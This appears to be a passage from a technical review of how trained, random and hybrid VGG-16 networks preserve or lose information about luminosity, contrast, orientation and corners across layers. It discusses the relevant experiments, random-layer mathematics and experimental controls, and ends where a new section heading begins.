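Feature information concerns single units, but reconstructing images can show what a whole layer contains. In their 2016 study of VGG-19, He and colleagues started from white noise and adjusted the pixels until a layer's activations matched those for a photograph. With random weights, the photograph's rough contours were visible even in reconstructions from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, reconstructions from the last pooling layer rarely showed even the contours.

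The random weights in these demonstrations were selected, which is a mild form of fitting. The researchers built the network one layer at a time, tried several sets of random weights for each layer, and kept the set that best reproduced a picture of a monkey. However, unselected random weights also gave lower errors than trained ones on another example photograph, so the selection did not create the advantage, though it made the results more stable.

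A failed random control can be misleading. In the 2016 study, He and colleagues rescaled the contribution of each layer in a random VGG and generated textures almost as good as those from trained weights. Another group had earlier got only noise from a random VGG, which suggested that trained filters were essential, but that failure probably came from badly scaled layers rather than the lack of training.

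In 2017, He and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16 itself with a different method. They kept VGG-16's weights fixed, either trained or random, and trained a second network to reconstruct the original photograph from its activations. On 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the reconstruction error rose steeply with depth for the trained VGG-16 and only slowly for the random one. In AlexNet, the trained and random networks had nearly the same error at the third convolutional layer, the only one compared, so the size of the gap depends on the architecture.

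If a program can recover the contours in a photograph from a random layer, the layer must still contain information about edges, spread over many units. The high reconstruction error for trained layers is consistent with the idea that they discard details irrelevant to classification. It does not prove this, because a trained layer may keep these details in a form that is harder to turn back into pixels, as He and colleagues point out.

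### A feature that never builds up

The random network's orientation curve doesn't fall steeply after the fifth layer, but it also has no peak, so we can't tell from it what random layers would do to the trained network's fifth-layer activations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that orientation information falls from 0.30 to 0.05 across the layers of the trained network but stays near 0.10 throughout the random one. This comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to training in the later layers, because the random network's early layers are random too, so its later layers never receive the trained early layers' output. Given that output, random later layers might keep the information at 0.30, in which case the later layers' training would be responsible for the whole drop. They might also reduce it to 0.05 or lower, and then the later layers' training would not be needed to explain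 any of it. The comparison therefore doesn't justify attributing the drop from 0.30 to 0.10 to the architecture and the remaining 0.05 to training.

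## Building a hybrid VGG-16 and what it showed

A hybrid network gets around this problem by feeding the output of trained early layers into random later ones. Muratore and colleagues built hybrids of VGG-16 and tracked all four image features through the layers. Contrast information kept rising in the random convolutional layers, while orientation information fell substantially.

### The construction

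A researcher can build and measure a hybrid in five steps:

1. Load a trained VGG-16 and choose the checkpoint layer $\ell^*$.
2. Keep the trained weights and biases of layers 1 to $\ell^*$.
3. Give every later layer random weights, drawn as for a new network, and do not train them.
4. Run the photographs through the network and compute the feature information $U$ at every layer, exactly as for the trained network.
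5. Repeat with new random weights, and then with other values of $\ell^*$.

A hybrid with $\ell^* = 5$ keeps the trained values of about 555,000 of the network's 138 million parameters, or 0.4%. It is useless for recognition because its last layer computes the category scores with random weights, but $U$ can still be measured because it depends only on the activations.

Up to the checkpoint layer, the hybrid's curve matches the trained network's apart from sampling noise. If it then falls as far as the trained network's, random layers are enough to produce the decay. If it stays higher, the difference is information pruning. If it falls further, the trained later layers protect the feature. This last result would be expected for object category, but Muratore and colleagues describe hybrids only for the four simple features.

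Hybrids with neighbouring checkpoint layers are especially informative. In a hybrid with $\ell^* = 2$, the third layer is the first random one and receives the same input as the trained third layer, so the difference in $U$ at that layer is the effect of training that layer alone. In later layers, the difference combines the effects of training several layers.

| Feature and checkpoint layers | Information after the checkpoint |
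|---|---|
| Luminosity ($\ell^*$ = 1, 2, 3) | Higher than in the trained network throughout |
| Contrast ($\ell^*$ = 3, 5, 7, 9, 11) | Rises through the random convolutional layers, then drops in the second fully connected layer |
| Orientation ($\ell^*$ = 5) | Drops a long way from layer 6 on, but stays well above the trained network in the last layers |
| Corners | Similar to orientation, with more noise |

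The main text gives the spread over five repetitions only for the trained and fully random networks, so small bumps in the hybrid curves deserve little weight.

### Luminosity and contrast

All three luminosity hybrids keep the trained network's first layer, which loses a great deal of luminosity information, so they test only what happens to the rest. Random layers preserve more of it than trained layers do, so training reduces luminosity information in the later layers as well as in the first.

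The contrast result is the strongest evidence for pruning. In the trained network, contrast information falls steeply after the third layer. In the hybrid with $\ell^* = 3$, the later layers have the same third-layer input, pooling and growing receptive fields, yet contrast information rises, partly because activations in random layers grow and shrink with the strength of their input. So neither pooling nor larger receptive fields make the decline in the convolutional layers inevitable. The changing meaning of contrast doesn't either, because although Sobel averages over larger patches may be harder or easier to read from a unit, the patches are the same in both networks.

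By the eleventh convolutional layer, single units in the trained network have lost much of their contrast information. If the rising trend in the late-checkpoint hybrids also holds for $\ell^* = 11$, single units in the random twelfth and thirteenth layers carry more of it again. Those layers receive input only from the eleventh, so by the data processing inequality, the eleventh layer as a whole must contain any contrast information their units carry. In that case, at least some of the information that seems to disappear from trained units is still in the network, either spread across units or in a form that the measure doesn't register.

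The bins could hide it in that second way, because a few extreme activations limit how high a trained unit's $U$ can be. A random unit adds up thousands of activations with random weights, and such sums tend to be distributed more like a bell curve, which allows a much higher $U$. Some of the rise in the hybrids could come from this change in the shape of the distribution. Bins holding equal numbers of activations would remove that effect.

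Muratore and colleagues don't explain the drop in the second fully connected layer. Larger receptive fields can't be the reason, because units in the first fully connected layer already receive input from the whole image. Pooling can't be the reason either, because there is none between the two layers.

### Orientation and corners

In the hybrid with $\ell^* = 5$, orientation information is at its peak when it reaches the random layers. Much of it is gone from the sixth layer onward, but the last layers still have substantially more than those of the trained network. Muratore and colleagues conclude that the first reduction happens even without training, probably because of architectural constraints such as the growth of receptive fields, and that the further reduction in the last layers requires training.

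The second half of this conclusion follows from the comparison. The first half needs more care, because "constraint" suggests that the architecture would reduce orientation information with any weights, and the experiment tried only random ones. A sixth-layer filter with a weight of 1 at the centre of one input channel and 0 everywhere else would copy that channel. The ReLU would leave the copy unchanged, because the previous layer's ReLU has already removed any negative values. No later convolutional layer in VGG-16 has fewer channels than the one before it, so the network could copy all 256 channels of the fifth layer forward this way, and only max-pooling would alter them.

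Even in such a copying network, $U$ would probably fall. The measure compares a unit's activation with the dominant direction in its whole theoretical receptive field, which is 24 pixels wide in the fifth layer and 196 in the thirteenth. An edge in a small central region of a photograph often runs in a different direction from the main lines of the scene. This part of the fall could fairly be called a constraint. The rest of the hybrid's drop would come from the random weights, which blend channels that prefer different orientations. The published hybrids can't separate these two causes, but running the copying network as another control would.

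The corner results resemble the orientation results but don't add much independent support, because they rest on too few images.

### Dividing the drop

Suppose again that orientation information is 0.30 in the fifth layer of the trained network and 0.05 in its last layer, and that a hybrid with $\ell^* = 5$ ends at 0.18. These numbers are invented. The trained network's drop then splits as follows:

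$$\underbrace{0.30 - 0.05}_{0.25} = \underbrace{(0.30 - 0.18)}_{0.12} + \underbrace{(0.18 - 0.05)}_{0.13}$$

Random layers reproduce 0.12 of the 0.25, or 48%, and the other 0.13 requires trained weights after layer 5.

The hybrid's drop of 0.12 depends on how its random weights were drawn. With a different distribution, or with nonzero biases, the hybrid might end at 0.22 or at 0.10, and the share of the decay attributed to the architecture would change from 48% to 32% or 80%, even though the trained network was the same. The drop therefore doesn't establish that the architecture causes 48% of the decay and training causes 52%.

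The trained layers also may not be doing what the random layers do plus something extra. Random layers might lose orientation information by blending channels, while trained layers keep the channels separate and lose the information in another way, such as by having units that respond only to a particular part of an object. The entire 0.25 drop would then come from a process that doesn't occur in the hybrid. The hybrid therefore shows how much orientation information random layers can remove, but not how the trained layers remove it.

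The 0.13 doesn't divide neatly among the later layers either. Suppose someone randomised layers 6–9 and layers 10–16 separately and got these results, also invented:

| Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–16 | Orientation information in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.18 |
| Trained | Random | 0.10 |
| Random | Trained | 0.17 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.05 |

If layers 6–9 are switched from random to trained weights first, the information falls by 0.08, and then switching layers 10–16 lowers it by another 0.05. In the opposite order, switching layers 10–16 lowers it by 0.01 and then switching layers 6–9 lowers it by 0.12. The total is 0.13 either way, and neither order is the correct one. The 2022 hybrids always keep trained weights from the input upward, so they can be used to measure the changes only in the first order.

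### How far the pruning claim holds

Muratore and colleagues posted a preprint in May 2022 with hybrids for luminosity and contrast only. From these they concluded that pruning takes place across the whole network as a result of training and is "not a trivial byproduct of architectural constraints", such as the growth of receptive fields. The conference version later that year added hybrids for orientation and corners. It describes the orientation results as only partly consistent with those for luminosity and contrast, and gives the growth of receptive fields as a likely reason for the drop seen without training. Yet its discussion repeats the preprint's sentence about pruning word for word, with the same example.

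The sentence fits the results for contrast well, at least for single units in the convolutional layers. It's too strong for orientation, where random layers cause a large drop on their own. "Across the whole network" is also too broad, since the conference version itself places the extra effect of training on orientation in the last layers. The hybrids support the claim that training pushes information about the tested features below the level that random layers would leave, and that random layers already cause much of the decline for orientation and probably for corners.

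The conference version calls pruning an "active process". The hybrids show that the loss of contrast information depends on training, but not that the loss is useful. Muratore and colleagues suggest that this information may become useless or even harmful once the network has used it to build edge detectors. The loss could equally be a side effect of building detectors for objects. A hybrid can't settle this, because it has almost no classification accuracy. One would have to train a network that keeps contrast information in its late units and test whether it recognises objects less well.

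The main text of the conference version reports that the feature curves were largely the same after the ReLU and in other VGG networks, but it describes these checks for the trained and fully random networks, before it introduces the hybrids. The other VGG networks are also a fairly weak test of generality because they share VGG-16's small filters and five pooling steps. A better test appears in a March 2022 abstract, *Similar reformatting of object manifolds across rat visual cortex* (Muratore, 2022), which describes luminosity and contrast measurements in AlexNet as well as VGG-16. Contrast information again rose in early layers and fell afterwards because of training. The abstract doesn't mention hybrids, and neither later version gives the AlexNet results.

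### The parallel with the rat

This work began with recordings from the rat's visual cortex. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* describes 771 neurons or small clusters of neurons recorded in 26 anaesthetised rats, from the primary visual cortex (V1) through three further areas, the last of which is called LL. The median information they carried about which picture was on the screen fell from about 0.12 bits in V1 to about 0.06 in LL. Most of the loss was information about brightness, but information about contrast fell too. Muratore and colleagues loosely equate the four areas with layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16. That would explain why contrast information doesn't rise before falling in the rat data, since the rise would happen in the retina and thalamus, which weren't recorded. The match is worse for corners, because the share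 of neurons tuned to pairs of orientations grows along the rat's pathway, whereas corner information in VGG-16 already peaks in layer 5. More importantly, nobody can build a rat with an experienced V1 and random later areas, so the VGG-16 result shows at most that learning could produce such a decline. A later paper from the same group, *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* (Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan, 2025), also gives reason for caution about the comparison. It found that the middle layers of VGG-16 accounted well for rats' recognition of resized, shifted and rotated objects, but only the final layers reached the rats' tolerance for partly hidden objects and outlines. The rats also relied on the same parts of an object more consistently than the network did.

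### Residual networks and transformers

Feature information requires a definite patch of the image for each unit, and that patch is harder to choose in newer architectures. In a residual network, connections that skip layers add earlier activations to later ones, so a unit gets some of its input through many layers and some through few. One can still calculate the outer limit of the unit's receptive field, but its activation may depend mostly on a much smaller area.

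A vision transformer divides the image into square patches and uses attention, which lets the activations for each patch depend on those for every other patch. From the first attention layer onward, a unit's theoretical receptive field is the whole image. Contrast measured over that field would be a single number per photograph, the same for every unit, and an edge in one corner would hardly affect it.

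Muratore and colleagues suggest using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change a unit's activation. A researcher could define the patch as the region with large gradients. However, gradients depend on the weights, so a hybrid and a trained network would get different patches, and the feature would no longer be the same in both. Using the trained network's patches for both would avoid this, but they would fit the hybrid less well.

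One can also use simple images with the same orientation throughout, such as stripes or lines, instead of patches. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) measures how similarly a layer represents lines of different orientations, then compares the result with a template in which similarity decreases as the angle between the lines grows. Early layers matched the template after training, whereas untrained models did not organise images by orientation.

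*IRIS* (2026) tracked the orientation selectivity of units in a large vision transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, across checkpoints saved during training. Compared with an untrained version, the trained network had more orientation-selective units in its early and middle layers, and its deep layers were less selective. The early layers settled very early in training, while the deep layers kept losing selectivity gradually. This resembles the curve in VGG-16, which suggests that the pattern isn't unique to convolutional networks. As with VGG-16, however, a comparison with an untrained network can't show whether random deep layers would also have lost the orientation signal that trained middle layers supply.

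With newer architectures, researchers must also choose which parameters to randomise. To test heat maps that show which pixels drive a decision, *Playing the network backward* (2026) re-initialised trained networks step by step from the output towards the input, producing a series of hybrids with ever earlier checkpoint layers. In the vision transformer, this left several trained parts in place even at "full randomisation", including the weights that determine which pieces of the image attend to which. In the residual network, it kept the trained batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages collected during training. Those averages describe the trained layer's output and may fit a random layer badly. Two hybrids with the same checkpoint layer can therefore differ a good deal in how random they are.

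### Work since 2022

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 hybrid experiments with feature information as the measure, in VGG-16 or any other network. Two studies from October 2026 use related designs.

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) examined TabPFN-3, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In the trained model, the number of dimensions that the activations effectively occupied grew and then shrank over the layers on every dataset tested. When the researchers randomised the 24 main blocks but kept the trained input stage, the number stayed flat, as it did in a fully random model, so the rise and fall depend on the trained blocks. The architecture may partly explain why the number stayed flat. If each block adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks usually do, a random block can leave much of its input intact, whereas a random layer in VGG-16 replaces its input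 entirely.

The closer extension is by Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested VGG-16 and eight other convolutional networks by making one layer at a time random while its input still came from trained layers. Each test amounts to a hybrid whose checkpoint is just before the layer in question, measured only at the first random layer. For each layer, they took one small patch of its input from each of 40,000 photographs, computed the layer's output for that patch in all channels, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. The score on 8,000 other photographs is

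$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the patches}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than guessing the average patch.

In VGG-16, reconstruction was close to perfect in the first layer, but by the last convolutional layer the score was between 0.1 and 0.4. Random layers did slightly better than trained ones, scoring 0.029 higher on average over the 13 convolutional layers and higher in 10 of them. Across networks, trained weights scored from 0.103 lower than random ones, in AlexNet, to 0.039 higher, in an 18-layer residual network trained on small images.

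A gap of 0.029 looks small next to the contrast result, where trained and random layers moved in opposite directions, but small losses could add up over ten layers. The decoder uses all channels at once, while $U$ is computed for one unit at a time. If a trained layer passes on almost as much of its input as a random one, yet its single units carry much less information about contrast, then training most likely changes how contrast information is distributed over the units more than it changes the total. The late-checkpoint hybrids also support this explanation. The evidence is still indirect, because the reconstruction score covers everything in the patch and could hide a large loss of contrast information.

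The study also shows that a drop in random layers depends partly on their input, not only on the architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues compared a VGG-16 trained to distinguish 10 categories of small images with one trained to distinguish 100. In the last convolutional layer, the trained scores were 0.98 and 0.75. Averaged over all layers, the 100-category network scored 0.124 lower with trained layers and 0.123 lower with random ones. The difference therefore came from the input that earlier layers supplied. The drop in the orientation hybrid likewise depends on the first five layers, which are trained. With different trained early layers, the same random layers might lose more or less.

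Finally, Spiridonov and colleagues copied properties of the trained weights onto random layers, one at a time. A layer's weights stretch some directions of its input more than others. In VGG-16, copying the trained directions raised the average score by 0.029, and copying the trained amounts of stretching lowered it by 0.025. Shifting each channel's bias so that the channel was active as often as its trained counterpart lowered the score by 0.068. These effects sum to −0.064, more than twice the actual difference of −0.029, so the effect of training isn't a simple sum of separate contributions.

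The last of these changes would be worth trying in a contrast hybrid. Shifting a bias moves all of a unit's activations by the same amount, which leaves $U$ unchanged in that layer because $U$ is measured before the ReLU. But from the next layer on, the input would contain as many zeros as in the trained network. If contrast information then fell steeply in the random layers, the trained network's decline would depend largely on how rarely its units are active, and less on which patterns they respond to.

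## What random layers do to the signals they receive

Hybrids are harder to interpret because their random layers don't pass on all features equally well. Random layers preserve the overall strength of a response better than the pattern of which channels respond, which may be why contrast information rises in the VGG-16 hybrids while orientation information falls.

### Response strength

As in the fully random network, doubling the input of random layers with zero biases doubles their output. Let $h$ be the activations of the checkpoint layer and $F(h)$ the activations of any later layer in the hybrid. Then

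$$F(\lambda h) = \lambda F(h) \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0$$

Single units in the third layer carry a lot of information about contrast, so a photograph with faint edges probably gives a weak $h$, and the random layers keep it weak through to the output. Fading a photograph doesn't shrink $h$ in exact proportion, though, because the trained layers do have biases.

Random convolution also averages this strength over the image. Let $q_\ell(p)$ be the mean squared activation over all channels at position $p$ of layer $\ell$, after the ReLU. If the next layer's weights are independent and come from a normal distribution centred on zero, then, averaged over many draws of those weights,

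$$\mathbb{E}\big[q_{\ell+1}(p)\big] = \frac{k}{9}\sum_{d} q_\ell(p+d)$$

Here $d$ runs over the nine positions under a 3 × 3 filter, and $k$ depends only on the size of the weights and the number of channels. Squares are never negative, so strong responses in one place can't cancel strong responses in another. After several layers, the typical size of an activation reflects the average response strength over a wide area. The contrast measure in the 2022 study is also a wide-area average, taken over the unit's receptive field.

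This suggests that the contrast result arises because the early trained layers turn contrast into response strength, and the random layers then average that strength over roughly the area on which the researchers measured contrast. Muratore and colleagues don't propose this explanation, which is only an inference from the arithmetic. One could test it without running any new networks by dividing each photograph's late activations by the length of $h$, the square root of its summed squares. By the first equation above, this gives exactly the activations that the random layers would have had if every photograph had produced an equally strong $h$. If contrast information still rose, the explanation would be wrong. It is incomplete in any case, because scaling also holds in the random fully connected layers, yet contrast information drops in the second of them.

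Max-pooling may even increase contrast. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that the larger of two standard normal variables has an expected square of 1, whatever their correlation. In VGG-16, the ReLU also sets negative values to zero, which makes the expected square depend on the correlation. A short calculation gives 0.5 after pooling two identical activations and 0.91 after pooling two unrelated ones. Pooling therefore boosts the signal where neighbouring activations differ, which is likely to be in areas with a lot of detail.

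### Similarity between images

Random ReLU layers also make the responses to different images more alike. If $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for two images, the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity:

$$c = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

It is 1 if the two patterns differ only in overall strength. In 2009, Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived the formula that determines how a very wide random ReLU layer changes this similarity:

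$$c_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left[\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\right]$$

A measure of similarity developed for another kind of classifier, the support vector machine, has been shown to match what an infinitely wide random layer computes.

The case $c = 0$ shows where the formula comes from. A random unit applies the same weights to both inputs, so its two activations are normally distributed with correlation $c$, here zero. After the ReLU, the product of the two averages $1/(2\pi)$, and the square of each averages $1/2$. The new similarity is the ratio of these, $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. It is above zero because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so two unrelated patterns overlap but can't cancel. Applying the formula again and again gives:

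| Random layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two initially unrelated inputs | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

A hybrid with $\ell^* = 3$ has ten random convolutional layers. Martens and colleagues calculate that after 100 layers, every pair of inputs has a similarity between 0.996 and 1, even if the two started as exact opposites.

The formula assumes a fully connected layer with very many units, zero biases, and independent normal weights centred on zero. Normality probably matters least, since a sum of thousands of random terms is close to normal anyway. He and colleagues also tried uniform, logistic and Laplace weights in their random VGG-16, and with suitable settings they could reconstruct images about equally well from all of them. Layers of limited width follow the same trend with more scatter. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*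 (2023) tracked the angle between two inputs through 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer and concluded that any two inputs become more nearly parallel with depth.

In a convolutional layer, the formula applies separately at each position only if each filter uses input from only one position. Martens and colleagues arrange this by starting every filter weight at zero except those in the centre. The filters of an ordinary random VGG-16 have nonzero weights at all nine positions, so one must first compute the similarity of the two 3 × 3 patches, including all their channels, and then apply the formula. If two photographs are alike in one corner and different in another, these local differences in similarity gradually average out. Average pooling mixes positions in a similar way. Max-pooling has no general formula of this kind, because its output depends on more than the similarities.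 Martens and colleagues argue that max-pooling has little effect where neighbouring activations are almost equal, which is common in early layers.

Growing similarity gives contrast a further advantage. Suppose any two photographs have similarity $c$, and let $r$ be the length of a photograph's activations. Up to a constant factor, the activation of a unit in the next random layer is then

$$a = r\left(\sqrt{c}\,g + \sqrt{1-c}\,e\right)$$

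where $g$ is a random number fixed for the unit and $e$ is one that changes from photograph to photograph, both with variance 1. As $c$ approaches 1, the activation becomes $r$ times a constant, which is a clean measurement of response strength. If $r$ varies between photographs with a standard deviation of half its mean, variation in strength accounts for about 9% of the variance of a typical unit when $c = 0.32$ and about 58% when $c = 0.87$. This is an idealised calculation, but it shows how contrast information in single units could rise while most other differences between photographs fade.

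### Edges from many positions

A vertical and a horizontal edge of equal contrast can produce equally strong responses in different channels. Orientation is therefore encoded mainly in the pattern of $h$ across channels, not in its overall strength. In single units, random layers preserve this pattern less well than they preserve strength.

Growing receptive fields make this worse, because a random filter's weights at different positions are unrelated. A vertical edge may raise a unit's activation in one place and lower it in the next. As a simple model, suppose a unit receives input from $n$ positions, each with an edge that is either vertical ($s_p = 1$) or horizontal ($s_p = -1$), chosen independently with equal probability. The unit adds them up with random weights $w_p$. The correlation between its activation and the balance of the patch, $\sum_p s_p$, is

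$$\frac{\sum_p w_p}{\sqrt{n\sum_p w_p^2}}$$

For weights centred on zero, the correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.33 for 9 positions and 0.1 for 100. A filter with equal weights would have a correlation of 1. If all the edges in a patch run the same way, even random weights lose nothing. Muratore and colleagues kept the photographs with the strongest main direction, so their case should lie between these extremes. That fits their finding that random layers lose much but not all of the orientation information.

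Pooling keeps the largest activation in each channel separately. If a 2 × 2 block has a vertical edge in one corner and a horizontal edge in another, both responses survive, and the next layer receives them as if the edges were in the same place. Pooling also doubles the distance that later filters cover. But it does not necessarily remove orientation preferences by itself. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work by Saxe and colleagues, who found that random filters followed by pooling still respond selectively to particular frequencies wherever the pattern lies. A single stage like this mostly loses information about position, and selectivity for orientation weakens when further random filters combine the outputs of many such stages.

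Some evidence suggests that the shrinking grid matters more than the number of random layers. He et al. reconstructed a photograph of a cat with a random decoder, and the results got coarser with depth. They were about as coarse when the intermediate layers were skipped and the image was connected directly to a layer of the same size. He et al. suspected that the smaller grids of the deep layers were responsible. A trained decoder still recovered the image well from the deep random layers, so these layers kept the information but made it hard to extract. In a separate test, increasing the number of random channels from 4 up to 2,048 improved the reconstructions.

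Gilbert and colleagues offer a partial mathematical explanation. They prove that one can approximately reconstruct the input of a single random convolutional layer after max-pooling if the input is a combination of relatively few filter patterns. The guarantee depends on $\delta$, the amount by which the filters distort the squared lengths of such combinations. Using the same $\delta$ throughout, their bound on the relative error is

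$$\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}\sqrt{\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ this is 28%, but for $\delta$ above about 0.15 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the layer keeps both positive and negative activations, but the ReLU in VGG-16 keeps only the positive ones.

### Starting weights and biases

"Random weights" can mean several things, and the builder's choice among them can change a hybrid's curve. The main text of the 2022 study doesn't give the size of the random weights or mention biases, but it names PyTorch's VGG-16. PyTorch sets that network's biases to zero and draws its random convolutional weights from a normal distribution with variance $2/(9C)$, where $C$ is the layer's number of output channels. It gives the fully connected weights a standard deviation of 0.01.

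With zero biases, the size of the weights has no effect on feature information. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten multiplies every later activation by ten, and the 20 bins widen by the same factor, so $U$ stays the same. Weight size can still affect other measurements. In He and colleagues' experiments, weights with a standard deviation of 1 gave visibly worse reconstructions than smaller weights.

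Biases change this. *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry* (2018) includes them in the calculation of similarity. For two inputs of equal length, its formula reduces to

$$\rho = \frac{c + \beta}{1 + \beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a unit's two activations before the ReLU, and $\beta$ is the variance of the biases divided by the variance that the weighted inputs contribute. Both images get the same bias, so biases make them look more alike. If $\beta = 1$, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.5 before the ReLU and a similarity of 0.61 after it, instead of 0.32. Doubling the input also no longer doubles the output.

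A researcher could introduce such biases without noticing. PyTorch's separate reset function for individual layers, which many people would naturally use to randomise part of a trained network, draws smaller weights, with variance $1/(3m)$ for a unit with $m$ inputs. It also gives the biases this variance instead of setting them to zero. Each layer then shrinks the signal by a factor of about 2.4. If the mean squared activation at the checkpoint is 1 and every later unit has 4,608 inputs, the biases outweigh the signal by the sixth random layer (ignoring pooling). After that, whether a unit is active depends more on its bias than on the photograph, and the layers behave almost linearly. A hybrid built this way could have quite different curves from one made by copying trained early layers into a newly built VGG-16, though a paper might describe both as having "randomly initialised" later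 layers.

Mismatched starting weights can also affect a comparison with a fully random network. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained by four learning rules. Two of the four started from weights about 2.4 times larger than the untrained network's, so, as Leutenegger acknowledges, the untrained network was a properly matched control only for the other two.

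### Batch normalisation

The standard VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but many later convolutional networks do. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. In evaluation mode, it uses a stored mean and variance instead. In an untrained network, these are 0 and 1, so, as Leutenegger points out, batch normalisation does nothing. Such a network therefore lacks a step that its trained counterpart performs.

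Recalibrating avoids this by running images through the random network and storing the averages without changing any weights. Leutenegger did so with two sets of images at two resolutions, keeping the convolutional weights identical so that only the stored averages differed. The change in averages did not alter which network better matched human brain scans, although other choices in the analysis affected that comparison.

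Recalibration would probably matter more in a contrast hybrid. Subtracting a channel's average works like adding a bias, so response strength would no longer pass through in proportion. The subtraction would also remove the part of each unit's activation that all photographs share, which would keep similarity from building up from layer to layer. Contrast information might then rise less, or not at all, though nobody appears to have tested this. Results from hybrids of plain VGG-16 may therefore not carry over to the version with batch normalisation, even though their convolutional layers are the same.

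### How many random draws

Units in one random network aren't fully independent, because they share all the random layers before them. *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact result for fully connected ReLU networks. After $\ell$ layers of $n$ units, with weights scaled so that squared activations average 1, the squared activations of two units in the same layer have a covariance across draws of

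$$\left(1+\frac{5}{n}\right)^{\ell} - 1$$

After eight layers, this is 0.83 for layers of 64 units but only 0.08 for layers of 512. Drawing new weights averages out this shared variation, but measuring more units from the same draw does not. Most of VGG-16's convolutional layers are fairly wide, which may help explain why the random curves barely changed over five repetitions.

But five draws give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Muratore and colleagues also changed the units, photographs and weights together, so their error bars don't show how much of the variation came from the weights. Redrawing the weights while keeping the photographs and unit positions fixed would measure that part.

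### Random weights that match trained ones

A stricter control gives the random layers some of the statistical properties of trained ones. Matching only the overall variance of a layer's trained weights doesn't change $U$ if the biases are zero, for the reason given above. Matching their covariance, meaning how the weights within a filter vary together, does change it.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) used random filters matched to trained ones to explain why networks that first train on randomly labelled images often learn real labels faster afterwards. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but some of the benefit remained after they scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small network with one convolutional layer, they then replaced the trained filters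 with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the trained ones. The new filters reproduced the benefit within measurement error, so it did not depend on the particular filters the network had learned.

When a network is trained on random labels, the covariance of its first-layer filters comes from the images, since the labels contain no information. Maennel and colleagues prove that the filters' main directions of variation match those of the inputs in an idealised case, where the inputs are normally distributed and the starting weights favour no direction. They also built filters for three convolutional layers directly from the covariance of each layer's input, without any labels. After 100 training steps on small photographs in ten categories, test accuracy was 31% with ordinary starting weights and 40% with all three layers built this way. After 1,000 steps,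 the gap had narrowed to 53% against 56%. These experiments measured how fast networks learn and did not test what single units respond to.

The choice of control changes what it means to attribute a result to the "architecture alone":

| Random weights | What they share with the trained layer | If feature information decays as in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting weights, zero biases | Layer sizes, pooling and ReLU | The layer's trained weights aren't needed |
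| Same overall variance, zero biases | Also the overall size of the weights | Same conclusion, because $U$ ignores this size |
| Same mean and covariance | Also the patterns that tend to occur in its filters | The individual filters aren't needed, but these learned statistics may be |

Random first-layer filters with the same weight mean and covariance as trained filters would probably lose as much luminosity information as the trained ones. The mean and covariance determine the average and variance of the sum of a filter's weights, so if the trained filters' weights sum to nearly zero, the random filters' weights will too. Crediting this loss to the architecture would be misleading, because training balanced the weights.

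Covariance matching becomes less meaningful in deeper layers. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, enough for a rough estimate of how the weights vary together. The last convolutional layer has 512 filters with 4,608 weights each. A new filter drawn from the covariance of so few examples is a random blend of the existing filters, so before the ReLU, the "random" layer contains almost the same information as the trained one, redistributed among its units. Maennel and colleagues partly avoided this problem by combining filters from many training runs, 70 in one analysis. With only one trained VGG-16, a covariance-matched hybrid could test whether it matters how information is divided among units, but it could not show what the layer would do without training.

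## Other ways of mixing trained and random layers

Other researchers have built partly random networks, but they differ in which layers they randomise, whether they train the remaining layers further, and what they measure. Their results can look contradictory when the researchers were studying different questions.

| Layers with random weights | Further training | Measurement | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
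| All after the checkpoint layer (the hybrid VGG-16) | None | Feature information in single units | Does the decay need trained weights in the later layers? |
| The second layer, or the first two | None | Preference for textures over noise | Which layers need trained weights for this preference? |
| One layer, with all others trained | None | Classification error | Does classification need this layer's trained weights? |
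| The lowest few | All layers above them | Classification accuracy | Can later layers learn to use random features? |
| All from a chosen layer to the output | None | Change in a map of important pixels | Does the map depend on the weights? |

### Texture and a random second layer

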